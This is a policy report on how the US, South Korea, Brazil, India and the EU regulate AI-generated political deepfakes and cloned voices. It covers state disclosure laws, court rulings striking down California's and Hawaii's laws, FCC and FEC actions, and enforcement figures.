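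ElevenLabs has stricter checks for its more accurate voice clones. Its professional product requires the speaker to read a text aloud so that software can compare the voice with the uploaded recordings. For instant clones, the company still relies on the customer's word that they have permission. Requiring the reading for instant clones too would stop most people who use a politician's speeches to clone the voice without permission. It would also inconvenience customers with a legitimate reason to clone the voice of someone who cannot read aloud, such as a patient who has lost the ability to speak.

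None of these measures affects somebody who clones a voice with an open model on their own computer.

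## Have American laws on political deepfakes worked?

About 31 states had a law on political deepfakes by October 2026, but no public report seems to describe a fine or conviction under any of them for a fake political recording. Federal judges have ruled against the laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. The penalties against Steve Kramer came from older rules on telephone calls. Most of the state laws regulate publishing a fake, whatever software made it, so they can apply to someone who clones a voice on a private computer.

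### What the state laws require

Texas passed one of the earliest laws on political deepfakes in June 2019, and California followed that October, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of bills kept by a consumer group that campaigns for them. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports that the number of states with such laws rose from 21 to 28 during 2025. Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana passed laws in the first half of 2026. Both parties have supported the bills in every state that passed one. Governors have supported them less consistently, and Louisiana's vetoed two in 2024.

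The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state lawmakers, keeps the standard list of state laws on political deepfakes. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026), an Axios article, gives the list's total as about 31 states, at least 28 of which require a disclosure. The NCSL analyst Kuckuk (2025) sorted the laws by type for Utah legislators in *Deepfakes in Elections*. Except for the disclosure count, the table uses the states he named in June 2025.

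| Design | What it does | States |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Requires a label on AI-made election material | At least 28 (October 2026) |
| Ban near an election | Prohibits publishing deepfakes for a set period | Minnesota and Texas |
| Marks inside the file | Requires metadata showing the use of AI | Colorado and Utah |
| Platform duties | Makes platforms deal with election deepfakes | California |
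| Court orders | Lets a candidate or another person ask a judge to stop publication | Not counted |
| Fines and jail | Punishes the offender, sometimes more for a repeat offence or for inciting violence | Not counted |

Some states appear in more than one row because a disclosure rule also needs a penalty.

California's AB 2355 is a typical disclosure law. WashU Law's *Political Media* explains that it requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Many political deepfake laws apply only for a fixed period before an election, so a fake that is illegal in October may have been legal in June.

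Minnesota's ban goes furthest, covering unauthorised deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence an election, whether or not they are labelled. According to FindLaw, it applies for 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again during the voting period. Texas makes it a crime to publish a deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result, but its definition covers only video, so the law would not apply to a recording like the Biden robocall.

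Few states have written rules specifically for phone calls. Louisiana's law, in force since August 2026, explicitly covers them and requires any AI call in a public figure's voice to disclose the use of AI at the start, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Tennessee and Vermont require AI audio to open and close with a disclosure, but neither state's law mentions calls. A Pennsylvania bill that covers only audio deepfakes has not advanced since February 2025.

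A disclosure law can make the case against forgers easier to prove, even if they ignore it. A prosecutor who only has to show that an AI recording lacked the required notice doesn't have to argue about whether a primary was a real election or whether Biden was a candidate. New Hampshire passed two deepfake laws in the summer of 2024, too late to use against Kramer.

### How California's two laws fell

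On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of Kamala Harris in which a cloned voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk later shared it without the parody label. California Governor Gavin Newsom replied on X that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal" (Spoto, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He signed two deepfake laws on 17 September, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

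AB 2839 prohibited people from posting election communications that falsely showed candidates saying or doing things likely to harm them. It allowed satire only with a label, and even people who had merely received the material could sue. AB 2655 applied to large platforms.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the state's AB 2839 in October 2024. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in his *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. He spared one provision, which required a spoken disclosure on recordings without pictures, but held the whole law unconstitutional in his final ruling of 29 August 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025).

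Under the First Amendment, American courts presume that a law restricting speech based on its content is invalid. A state can save such a law only by showing that it serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible, a test called strict scrutiny. Judge Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but he found that AB 2839 restricted more speech than necessary, because the state could have relied on fact-checking and on critics answering the fake. He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that damaged a candidate but not those that flattered one.

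California replied that the law did not censor anyone, since satirists could keep their videos up by adding a label. Mendez answered that forcing comedians to announce their jokes would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). Kohls's lawyers said the required label was too large to fit on his videos. Mendez also found the law too vague, partly because the state could not say whether the Harris video broke it.

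Kohls was an easy plaintiff to side with. His video was labeled as parody and had an absurd script, so critics could easily answer it. Counter-speech works less well against a fake private conversation like the Slovak clip, which the supposed speakers could only deny. AB 2839 covered both kinds of fake, and that breadth was a large part of the problem.

A narrower law would have a better chance in court. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That would probably cover a call suggesting that voting in a primary uses up a person's vote in November, but it would not cover an invented confession to vote-rigging.

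### Section 230 and the platforms

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Candidates, election officials and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

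X and other platforms argued that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating a website as the publisher of what its users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. Mendez agreed at a hearing on 5 August 2025, saying that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". He did not decide the free speech arguments against AB 2655.

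The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has said since 2009 that deciding whether to take something down is a normal part of publishing. A state can argue that an order to follow a removal procedure does not make a platform liable for the video itself, and AB 2655 provided for orders, not damages. But the state would have to persuade the court to read its own precedent narrowly.

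California appealed in September 2025, and the other side responded in March 2026. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* defends the Section 230 ruling and adds the First Amendment as a second reason to uphold it. The court does not appear to have ruled. The arguments that Kohls's lawyers describe all concern AB 2655, so the judgment on AB 2839 may already be final. California passed another law, AB 502, in September 2026.

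Section 230 does not protect the person who made or posted the fake. If Mendez's reading holds, states can still sue the poster, who may be anonymous or abroad, but cannot order the platform to remove the post.

### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

Minnesota's law bans more than California's did, but its challengers have lost on procedural grounds. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, refused to block the law because Franson had waited 16 months after its passage to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The delay undercut her claim that the matter was urgent. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, had found that Kohls could not sue because nobody would reasonably think his labelled parodies were real.

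X brought its own case against Minnesota's ban. In July 2025 the court put X's constitutional claims on hold while Kohls's appeal was pending but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Provinzino rejected that claim in December because X had no reason to fear prosecution and therefore no standing to sue. The ban requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X's lawyer admitted that the company never shares deepfakes with that intent, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports.

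X lost that argument but got something close to an assurance that the ban doesn't apply to it. On this reading, a platform that only carries a fake is protected from liability in Minnesota, as it is in California. X's free speech claim appears to be undecided, so no court has yet ruled on whether Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment.

### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 banned "materially deceptive" media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or changing how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down in January 2026 after the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged it. She found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

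Montana's 2025 law looks milder, requiring a disclaimer on AI-made ads that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) counts its 60-day window back from the start of voting rather than election day.

Opponents filed three complaints under Montana's political deepfake law against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, over mailers about other politicians' voting records. The mailers used AI images of legislators with pride flags and oversized pronoun buttons. Bartel and his political committee sued in May 2026. The day before a hearing in August, the state's election regulator declared the mailers satire and promised to dismiss all three complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator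 Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

The case continued despite the concession, and Judge Susan Watters ruled on 16 September that the law probably violates the First Amendment. She also found that the earlier complaints gave Bartel good reason to expect more, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. Her order protects only Bartel and his committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else, though any other defendant would cite her ruling.

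The Montana ruling is a greater concern for other states than the California ruling, because most of them also rely on disclaimers. But Montana's rule depends on whether an ad is intended to harm a candidate, so it regulates viewpoint as well as labeling. A law like California's AB 2355, which requires the same notice on any AI-made ad from a political committee, avoids that objection, and Kohls did not challenge it.

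| Law | Design | Ruling | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Ban on deceptive election material, with labels for satire | Violates the First Amendment, August 2025 | Struck down |
| California AB 2655 | Removal duty for platforms | Conflicts with Section 230, August 2025 | Struck down; state appealed |
| Minnesota | Ban near conventions and elections | No ruling on free speech | In force |
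| Hawaii Act 191 | Ban on deceptive election media | Violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments, January 2026 | Struck down |
| Montana SB 25 | Disclaimer within 60 days of voting | Probably violates the First Amendment, September 2026 | Blocked for two plaintiffs only |

### Complaints in the 2026 campaign

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted more than 200 AI-generated ads by October 2026. Dale Leal reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that campaigns and outside groups had spent over $100 million on them, about 1% of all campaign advertising. There are few known legal complaints by comparison.

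The only reported criminal complaint under these laws was in Texas. In September, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's campaign ran AI-made ads showing his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin argued that the law's 30-day ban should be counted back from the start of early voting, which would have moved its start from 4 October to about 19 September. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later removed the ads. It is unclear whether her complaint led to their removal, and no charge has been reported.

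Cease-and-desist letters achieved even less. Derrick Van Orden posted a video in which an AI-generated version of Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic opponent for Congress in Wisconsin, said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Cooke's attorneys sent him a cease-and-desist letter at the end of September, and he responded with an AI-generated duck that yelled "cease and desist".

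In North Carolina, the Democrat Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to state senator Michael Lee in August. She had no deepfake law to rely on, because the state's two bills failed that month. Georgia also had no such law when Mike Collins's campaign used a deepfake to make Jon Ossoff appear to say things he hadn't said. Both chambers of Georgia's legislature passed versions of a bill in March 2025, but it failed the following January.

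Walker also points to a possible test of Arizona's rules in the suburbs east of Phoenix, though no ruling appears to be public. One of the state's 2024 laws lets a candidate ask a judge to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation. This approach deserves a proper test. The declaration doesn't remove the recording, so it raises fewer free speech problems than a ban, and it would give voters and platforms a court finding to cite. Its usefulness depends on how quickly courts rule, and in Punjab they took longer than a whole campaign just to get a recording tested.

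The targets in these complaints knew who had published the material and mostly objected to mockery or invented statements in open advertising. None of the complaints involved a fake that passed for a secret recording, so they provide little evidence of how well the laws would work against an anonymous clip released two days before a vote.

### A fake with a label

An ad from Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the Senate, shows how little viewers can learn from a disclosure. It depicts a lifelike James Talarico, Paxton's Democratic opponent, rewriting the Book of Genesis at a desk. A voice that seems to be Talarico's reads that God was nonbinary and created six genders. Dale Leal says the ad quotes things Talarico really said but puts them in an unbelievable setting. Walker describes Paxton's material as a mixture of real and inaccurate statements, which fits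 a script that presents Talarico's past remarks as scripture.

Twenty seconds into the ad, a line appears at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." Anyone who stops watching before then, sees only a clip of the opening, or hears the ad without seeing the screen gets no notice. The line also mentions only video, so a viewer could think the pictures are fake but the voice is a genuine recording.

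Texas did not require even this much disclosure. HB 366, a bill that would have required it, passed the state House in April 2025 and failed in June. The state's existing ban applies to videos made with intent to deceive, so the notice may have been useful mainly as a defence. A spoken warning at the start and end of the ad, which Tennessee and Vermont require for AI audio, would have fixed most of these faults. It would also have spoiled the ad, and Mendez objected to labels on satire for roughly that reason. His objection is weaker here because Paxton's campaign used a realistic voice and image of its opponent in a paid ad, and many viewers could not have told which words the opponent had actually said.

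### What Washington did

Congress has passed no law on AI in campaign ads. NCSL's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections* (2024) surveys the bills and agency proposals of the time. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned deceptive AI-made audio, images and video of federal candidates, and the AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required disclaimers. A Senate committee approved both in May 2024, but neither became law. The first was reintroduced in 2025 and did not pass. Another 2025 proposal, to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, might have overridden many of the state laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

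In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, turned down Public Citizen's request for a new rule. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The ban prohibits a candidate from falsely claiming to speak or act for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent. It might cover a fake message that seems to come from the other campaign, but probably not Paxton's ad, which his campaign released under its own name. The FEC's interpretation also does not require anyone to label deepfakes.

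In July 2024, the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters and cable and satellite operators to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated material. The stations and operators would have had to tell their audiences and record the answer in their public files. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who opposed the plan, became chairman in January 2025, and the FCC has not adopted it. The rule would not have covered ads on social media, where much AI-generated political material appears.

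The next request to the FCC was for looser rules. On 31 August 2026 the agency received a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, to let political callers reach mobile phones with "an artificial or prerecorded voice", including an AI-generated one, without the consent that the TCPA requires. The group's president compared such calls with messages about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, which the FCC already exempts.

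The group has a point about consistency, since such calls to landlines need no consent, and courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. Its comparison with delivery messages is weaker, because those concern a person's own business and most people want them. Senator Chuck Schumer raised a more serious objection, that campaigns could use an opponent's voice to spread lies. The waiver would not legalise false caller ID, for which the FCC fined Kramer, but it would remove one barrier for a deceptive caller who displayed a genuine number.

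Commissioner Anna Gomez said the change "would bring chaos so close to Election Day". Common Cause, the Campaign Legal Center and other groups also opposed it. The comment period closed on 19 October, and that day Reuters quoted an FCC spokesperson saying the agency had "zero plans" to act. As of 28 October the docket still showed no decision, so the consent rule appears to have lasted through the election on 3 November. The petition still seems to be pending.

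In mid-October, the FBI warned that scammers were using AI to imitate candidates and campaigns in order to collect fake donations and steal personal data. One scheme promised a guaranteed return from a "campaign pool" that would pay out if the candidate won. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) gives no number of cases or losses, and its headline is firmer than the FBI's statement that scammers "could exploit" the election. Prosecutors would not need a deepfake law for these schemes, because taking money by pretending to be a candidate is already fraud.

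## What have election rules on synthetic media achieved in other countries?

South Korea, Brazil and India have given officials powers over synthetic election media that American courts would probably strike down. The European Union places most of the legal duties on large platforms and the companies that make AI tools.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Enforcer | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
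| South Korea | No realistic AI-made campaign material in the 90 days before a vote; labels at other times | National Election Commission and police | Without delay after a request |
| Brazil | No deepfakes for or against a candidate; no new synthetic content showing candidates around voting day | Superior Electoral Court and regional electoral courts | Immediate |
| India | Labels on synthetic media; fast removal of unlawful posts | Courts and government authorities; the Election Commission for parties | Three hours after an order, two for some complaints |
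| European Union | Largest platforms must reduce risks to elections; AI audio must carry a mark, and deepfakes a disclosure | European Commission and national authorities | None in hours |

### South Korea's 90-day ban

Korean politicians first treated AI video as a campaign novelty. In the 2022 presidential race, the People Power Party (PPP) used an avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, to answer voters' questions online. That June, after Yoon had won, some of the party's local candidates used an avatar of him to fake his endorsement. The National Election Commission (NEC) could do little, because the law set no penalty for such fakes.

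In November 2023, a parliamentary committee considering the problem at first wanted to allow labelled AI material. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), it chose a blanket ban instead after Jang Dong-hyeok, now the PPP's leader, argued that the law could hardly define which videos counted as fake. The committee looked at a Californian law with a 60-day window but chose 90 days to match an existing Korean rule that stops lawmakers from publishing reports on their own work before a general election.

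South Korea's ban covers making, editing and distributing realistic AI material for a campaign. *涉Deepfake介選案 韓國警方突襲搜索慶尚南道廳* (楊, 2026) lists sound alongside images and video, and gives the penalty as up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $34,000). Outside the 90-day ban period, AI campaign material is legal if it carries a label.

South Korea's National Election Commission (NEC) began enforcing the rule on 29 January 2024 and had found 129 violations by 16 February, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). The NEC later reported much higher figures.

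| Election | Posts the NEC asked platforms to delete | People police investigated over deepfakes | People police referred for prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 388 | Not reported | Not reported |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 a week before the vote | 87 | 26 |

The first two totals come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. The 2026 total comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. It runs only to 27 May, so the final number was probably higher than in 2025. The NEC had counted 8,832 a week earlier, so it was sending about 210 requests a day.

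A 27-fold rise between 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of how many more fakes people made. Voice and video tools became better and cheaper that year, but the NEC may also have searched more thoroughly, and many posts can be copies of one video. By 2026 the NEC had a 440-member team for false information and defamation, and a detection program called Aegis, which the National Forensic Service and an electronics institute built.

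A request also doesn't guarantee that a post will be deleted. The NEC gave the PPP lawmaker Jung Heeyong figures on 251,379 illegal election posts from four elections between 2022 and 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* puts the number still online at about 10,000. That would be 4%, so platforms seem to comply with most requests, though the figures don't separate deepfakes from other violations.

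### Few people in court

Korean police closed their investigations of the 2026 local elections on 3 December, when the six-month limit for prosecuting most election offences ran out. They had investigated 8,192 people, the most since records began in 2010, but only 87 of them over deepfakes, according to *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026). They referred 26 of those 87 people for prosecution, while a year earlier they had referred three out of 26. Part of the increase may come from a change in criminal procedure that put the police in charge of every election case for the first time. They assigned 2,096 officers to the work.

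South Korea's rules on election deepfakes were two years old before they led to a fine. In December 2025, the National Election Commission (NEC) announced that a local branch had fined two people 5 million won each, or about $3,400. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) calls this the first enforcement of the rules. OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) reports that the NEC had already referred three people to the authorities over AI videos and images in the presidential race that May, so "first" can only refer to a completed penalty.

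A criminal conviction followed. In early 2026 a man seeking to become mayor of a district in Ulsan posted a fake news report that TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. AI had generated the newsreader's face and voice. The NEC complained to the police on 9 February, and he withdrew two weeks later. On 3 December a court in Ulsan announced that it had fined him 2 million won (about $1,400), according to 이 (2026), *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*.

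This conviction is weak evidence that the 90-day ban works. The NEC filed its complaint 114 days before the vote, when the ban had not yet started. The court convicted him under a separate clause that raises the penalty for spreading false statements by deepfake, which explains why the fine could be so far below the ban's minimum. The amount still matters, because in Korea a final fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence removes an elected official from office and bars the offender from running for five years.

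The most serious deepfake allegation of 2026 also led to charges over other conduct, namely campaign payments and officials' involvement in campaigning. In the race for governor of South Gyeongsang province, police investigated whether the incumbent's campaign had used public officials to make and spread fake videos of his opponent (OECD, *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation*, 2026). Officers searched the provincial government's offices six days after the vote, and on 2 December prosecutors indicted ten of the twelve people whom the police had referred. According to 정's *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* (2026), nine are charged with paying or accepting money for campaign videos and three with taking part in the campaign while working as officials, with some people in both groups. Payments leave records, and prosecutors can prove them without showing that a video deceived anyone.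 The fine in the Kramer case similarly rested on a false telephone number.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Congress had passed no law on AI in campaigns before the 2024 municipal elections, so the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which both runs elections and judges disputes about them, set the rules by resolution (Santano, 2025, *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*). The court defines a deepfake as any synthetic audio or video digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person (Correio Braziliense, 2026).

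Campaigns may not use deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person imitated. The rule's definition of a deepfake clearly includes cloned voices without images, which the Texas law does not cover. The rule also seems to forbid uses that other countries tolerate, such as cloning a politician's own voice to speak another language, or campaigning with deepfakes of dead leaders, as has happened in India and Indonesia.

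AI material other than deepfakes is legal if it carries a label, but the line between the two has become hard to draw. Election law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes point out in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that a deepfake used to mean an altered version of an existing video. Generators can now produce the same result without a source video, so the rules can treat two similar clips differently.

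In March 2026 the court added a ban on publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban runs from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It covers even labelled content, and anything that breaks it must be removed immediately (TSE, 2026). Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports that the judges adopted the ban unanimously.

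This is a silence period for synthetic media alone, and it fits the timing of the hardest cases. The Slovak clip appeared two days before the vote, the Nigerian one the day before and the BJP's recordings in Maharashtra a few hours before. Under a Brazilian-style blackout, a platform would only have to decide whether such a clip was synthetic, not whether it was deceptive. Even that is hard, as the Thiagarajan recordings show. The word "new" may also cause trouble, because it is unclear whether someone may repost a clip that first appeared a week earlier.

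Brazil handles edited copies better than Meta does. According to a presentation by TRE-MT, the electoral court of the state of Mato Grosso, a removal order also covers copies that are substantially similar to the condemned post. These include excerpts, sped-up versions, copies with added subtitles, and the soundtrack of a banned video circulating as a separate audio file. Meta's promise to look for copies covers only identical ones. Since 2024, the rules of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) have also made platforms jointly liable if they fail to take down unlabelled AI material immediately during a campaign.

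### Brazilian cases

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, took a year and a half to settle a case about an altered voice from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza. One of its judges found that a social media post was a deepfake because it altered a person's image and voice, and that a fine applied. Evandro Leitão, who won the race, appealed, and the full court unanimously rejected his appeal on 8 May 2026 (TSE, 2026). The judge had described the offence as objective, which usually means no one has to prove an intent to deceive. That would make such cases much easier to win than one against the people who shared the Slovak clip.

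Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) moves faster when it only has to order a removal. Ahead of the October 2026 general election, the Liberal Party (PL) of former president Jair Bolsonaro complained about a video posted by Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy for the rival Workers' Party. The video appeared to use AI and had no clear label. Judge André Mendonça partly granted an urgent order, and the other judges upheld the removal, according to the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026).

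On 25 July the PL's national convention showed an AI version of Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest. Correio Braziliense described this as a use of deepfakes despite the ban. The party could answer that the ban applies only during the official campaign, which does not begin until mid-August. That defence is not very strong, because the court treated Farias's video as illegal early campaigning.

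### India's three-hour rule

India has focused on regulating platforms. On 10 February 2026 the IT ministry amended its rules for online services, and the changes took effect ten days later. Platforms' new duties include labelling synthetic material, attaching provenance information to it and handling users' complaints faster, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a takedown notice. The limit was previously 36 hours, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026).

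Platforms have two hours to act on some complaints from the people affected. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* (2026) mentions only intimate images shared without consent, while Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* (2026) includes impersonation. Outlook India is probably right, because the older rule, whose deadline the ministry shortened, already covered electronic impersonation. If so, a candidate whose voice has been cloned could complain directly to the platform without waiting for a court or an official to act.

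The labelling requirement became weaker before it was made law. In October 2025 the ministry proposed that labels cover a tenth of the picture or the first tenth of an audio clip, but the final version dropped the fixed size. MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* (2026) describes the package as a mixed result for social media companies, with lighter labelling duties and much shorter deadlines.

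The Election Commission followed its removal order of May 2024 with a separate advisory to parties on 24 October 2025, just before the election in the state of Bihar. It told them to put a label on AI material that covered a tenth of the screen or, for audio, ran for the first tenth of the clip. Parties also had to name whoever was responsible for the material and keep records of it. These records could be the most useful part, because an investigator could compare them with a disputed clip, although a party that wanted to deceive voters would leave the clip out.

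Neither set of rules reaches the channel that most worries officials in India, where seven states vote in 2027. In *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*, Nanjappa (2026) reports officials saying that legal requests work on YouTube, X and Instagram, but that people in rural areas receive fakes as WhatsApp forwards and cloned-voice broadcasts, and the damage is done before anyone can act. One official also predicted that groups that normally release five to ten fake videos of politicians a day would try for 100 to 150 as elections approached, partly to overwhelm fact-checkers. That forecast is harder to accept than the description of the channel, because the official is unnamed and no data supports it.

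### The European Union's two laws

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes, including audio, as one way to do this. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In guidelines from 2024, the Commission recommended clear labels for AI content and election teams with local knowledge. A platform may choose other measures if it can show they work as well.

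The Act had covered the largest platforms for about five weeks when the Slovak clip appeared, but the Commission is not known to have opened a case over their response. Its later election cases concern other matters:

- In April 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta over deceptive advertising and disinformation, and over the closure of CrowdTangle, the tool that Slovak investigators had used to count copies of the clip.
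- In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, it opened proceedings against TikTok over its recommendation system and its handling of political advertising.
- In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, over misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers.

None of the three depended on a cloned voice. The fine on X could still help researchers, who need a platform's data to measure how far a fake has spread.

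The second law is the AI Act. Article 50 requires companies that offer AI generators to mark their output, including audio, so that software can recognise it as synthetic. It also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to disclose when content they publish is a deepfake. The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as has the marking duty for new generators. For generators already on the market, the Commission had proposed delaying the marking duty until February 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026. National authorities enforce both duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but they have had little time to build an enforcement record.

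Article 50's duty to disclose would apply to a party or a political consultant, but not to a private person who clones a politician's voice for personal reasons. The maker of a free model has to add a mark, but users can often remove it. For satire, the law requires only a notice that does not spoil the work. This is less strict than California's rule on labelling parody, but any notice would spoil a fake secret recording.

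### Objections on free expression

Korea's ban is the least selective of these rules. It forbids realistic AI campaign material for three months, even when the material is labeled, flatters the candidate or deceives nobody. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why the agency interferes with supportive posts by a politician's fans. Some politicians complain that the ban takes away a cheap way to campaign and that nobody can police every supporter.

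The NEC's chairman, Roh Tae-ak, promised to "respond firmly" to deepfakes that undermine the election. Jang gave the better defence of a flat ban in 2023. If officials must judge which fakes are harmful, they will make political choices in the middle of a campaign. Under a flat ban they must still judge what is synthetic, and the NEC says it increasingly relies on its detection program, Aegis, because staff often cannot tell by eye. The detectors that Gris and colleagues tested often flagged genuine speeches as fake. Aegis may be far more accurate, but the published totals don't show how many of the roughly 10,000 requests concerned real recordings.

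SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* (2026) objects that India's amendments give officials more power to have posts removed and raise questions of due process. Policy Circle warns of opaque censorship and of costs that small platforms cannot bear, although it also presents the rules as an attempt to respond as fast as the harm occurs. Outlook India is concerned that platforms may have to disclose users' identities.

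The three-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete posts, because a platform that misses it can lose its legal protection for what users post, while one that deletes a lawful post risks very little. Three hours is far too short to test a recording. The disputed recording of Punjab police officers had still not been independently tested seven weeks after the vote, and officials in that position could use a three-hour order to remove evidence against themselves. The ruling party is not always the victim, since the BJP itself posted the Maharashtra recordings.

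In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the rules, orders removals and decides appeals. This concentrates power in one body, though as a court it at least gives reasons and hears appeals. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a note by civil society groups, finds both important advances and problems in the 2026 rules. The judge Dias Toffoli defended their strictness at a seminar in the Dominican Republic, according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

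The Fortaleza and Farias rulings both went against Workers' Party politicians. Two cases cannot establish bias, and the post in the Farias case lacked a label that the rules clearly required. The court's treatment of the AI Bolsonaro would be a better test of bias, because the PL complained about Farias.

In Europe, the dispute is mostly about the Digital Services Act. Members of the Trump administration have called it censorship. The European Commission replies that the Act requires platforms to manage risks and leaves the definition of illegal speech to other laws. Both are partly right. The Commission does not order the removal of particular clips, but a company facing a fine of 6% of turnover has a reason to remove more than the law requires.

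### Speed, copies and makers

Korea's deletion figures measure the NEC's work, but not how long posts stayed up before removal. In May 2026, for example, an image circulated of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a candidate for parliament, carrying shopping bags through a market. Thousands of people saw it before it emerged that AI had made it. His campaign denied involvement, and Korea JoongAng Daily did not identify who made it. An NEC official said the agency struggles to find fakes in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Voice messages spread easily in such chats, so the Korean totals probably undercount audio.

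Deadlines in India and Brazil start from an order or a complaint, so they are a poor measure of how long voters are exposed to a clip. Brazil's rule on similar copies should work better against repeat uploads, such as those of the fake Starmer recording. Researchers would need to count reuploads to establish whether platforms follow the rule.

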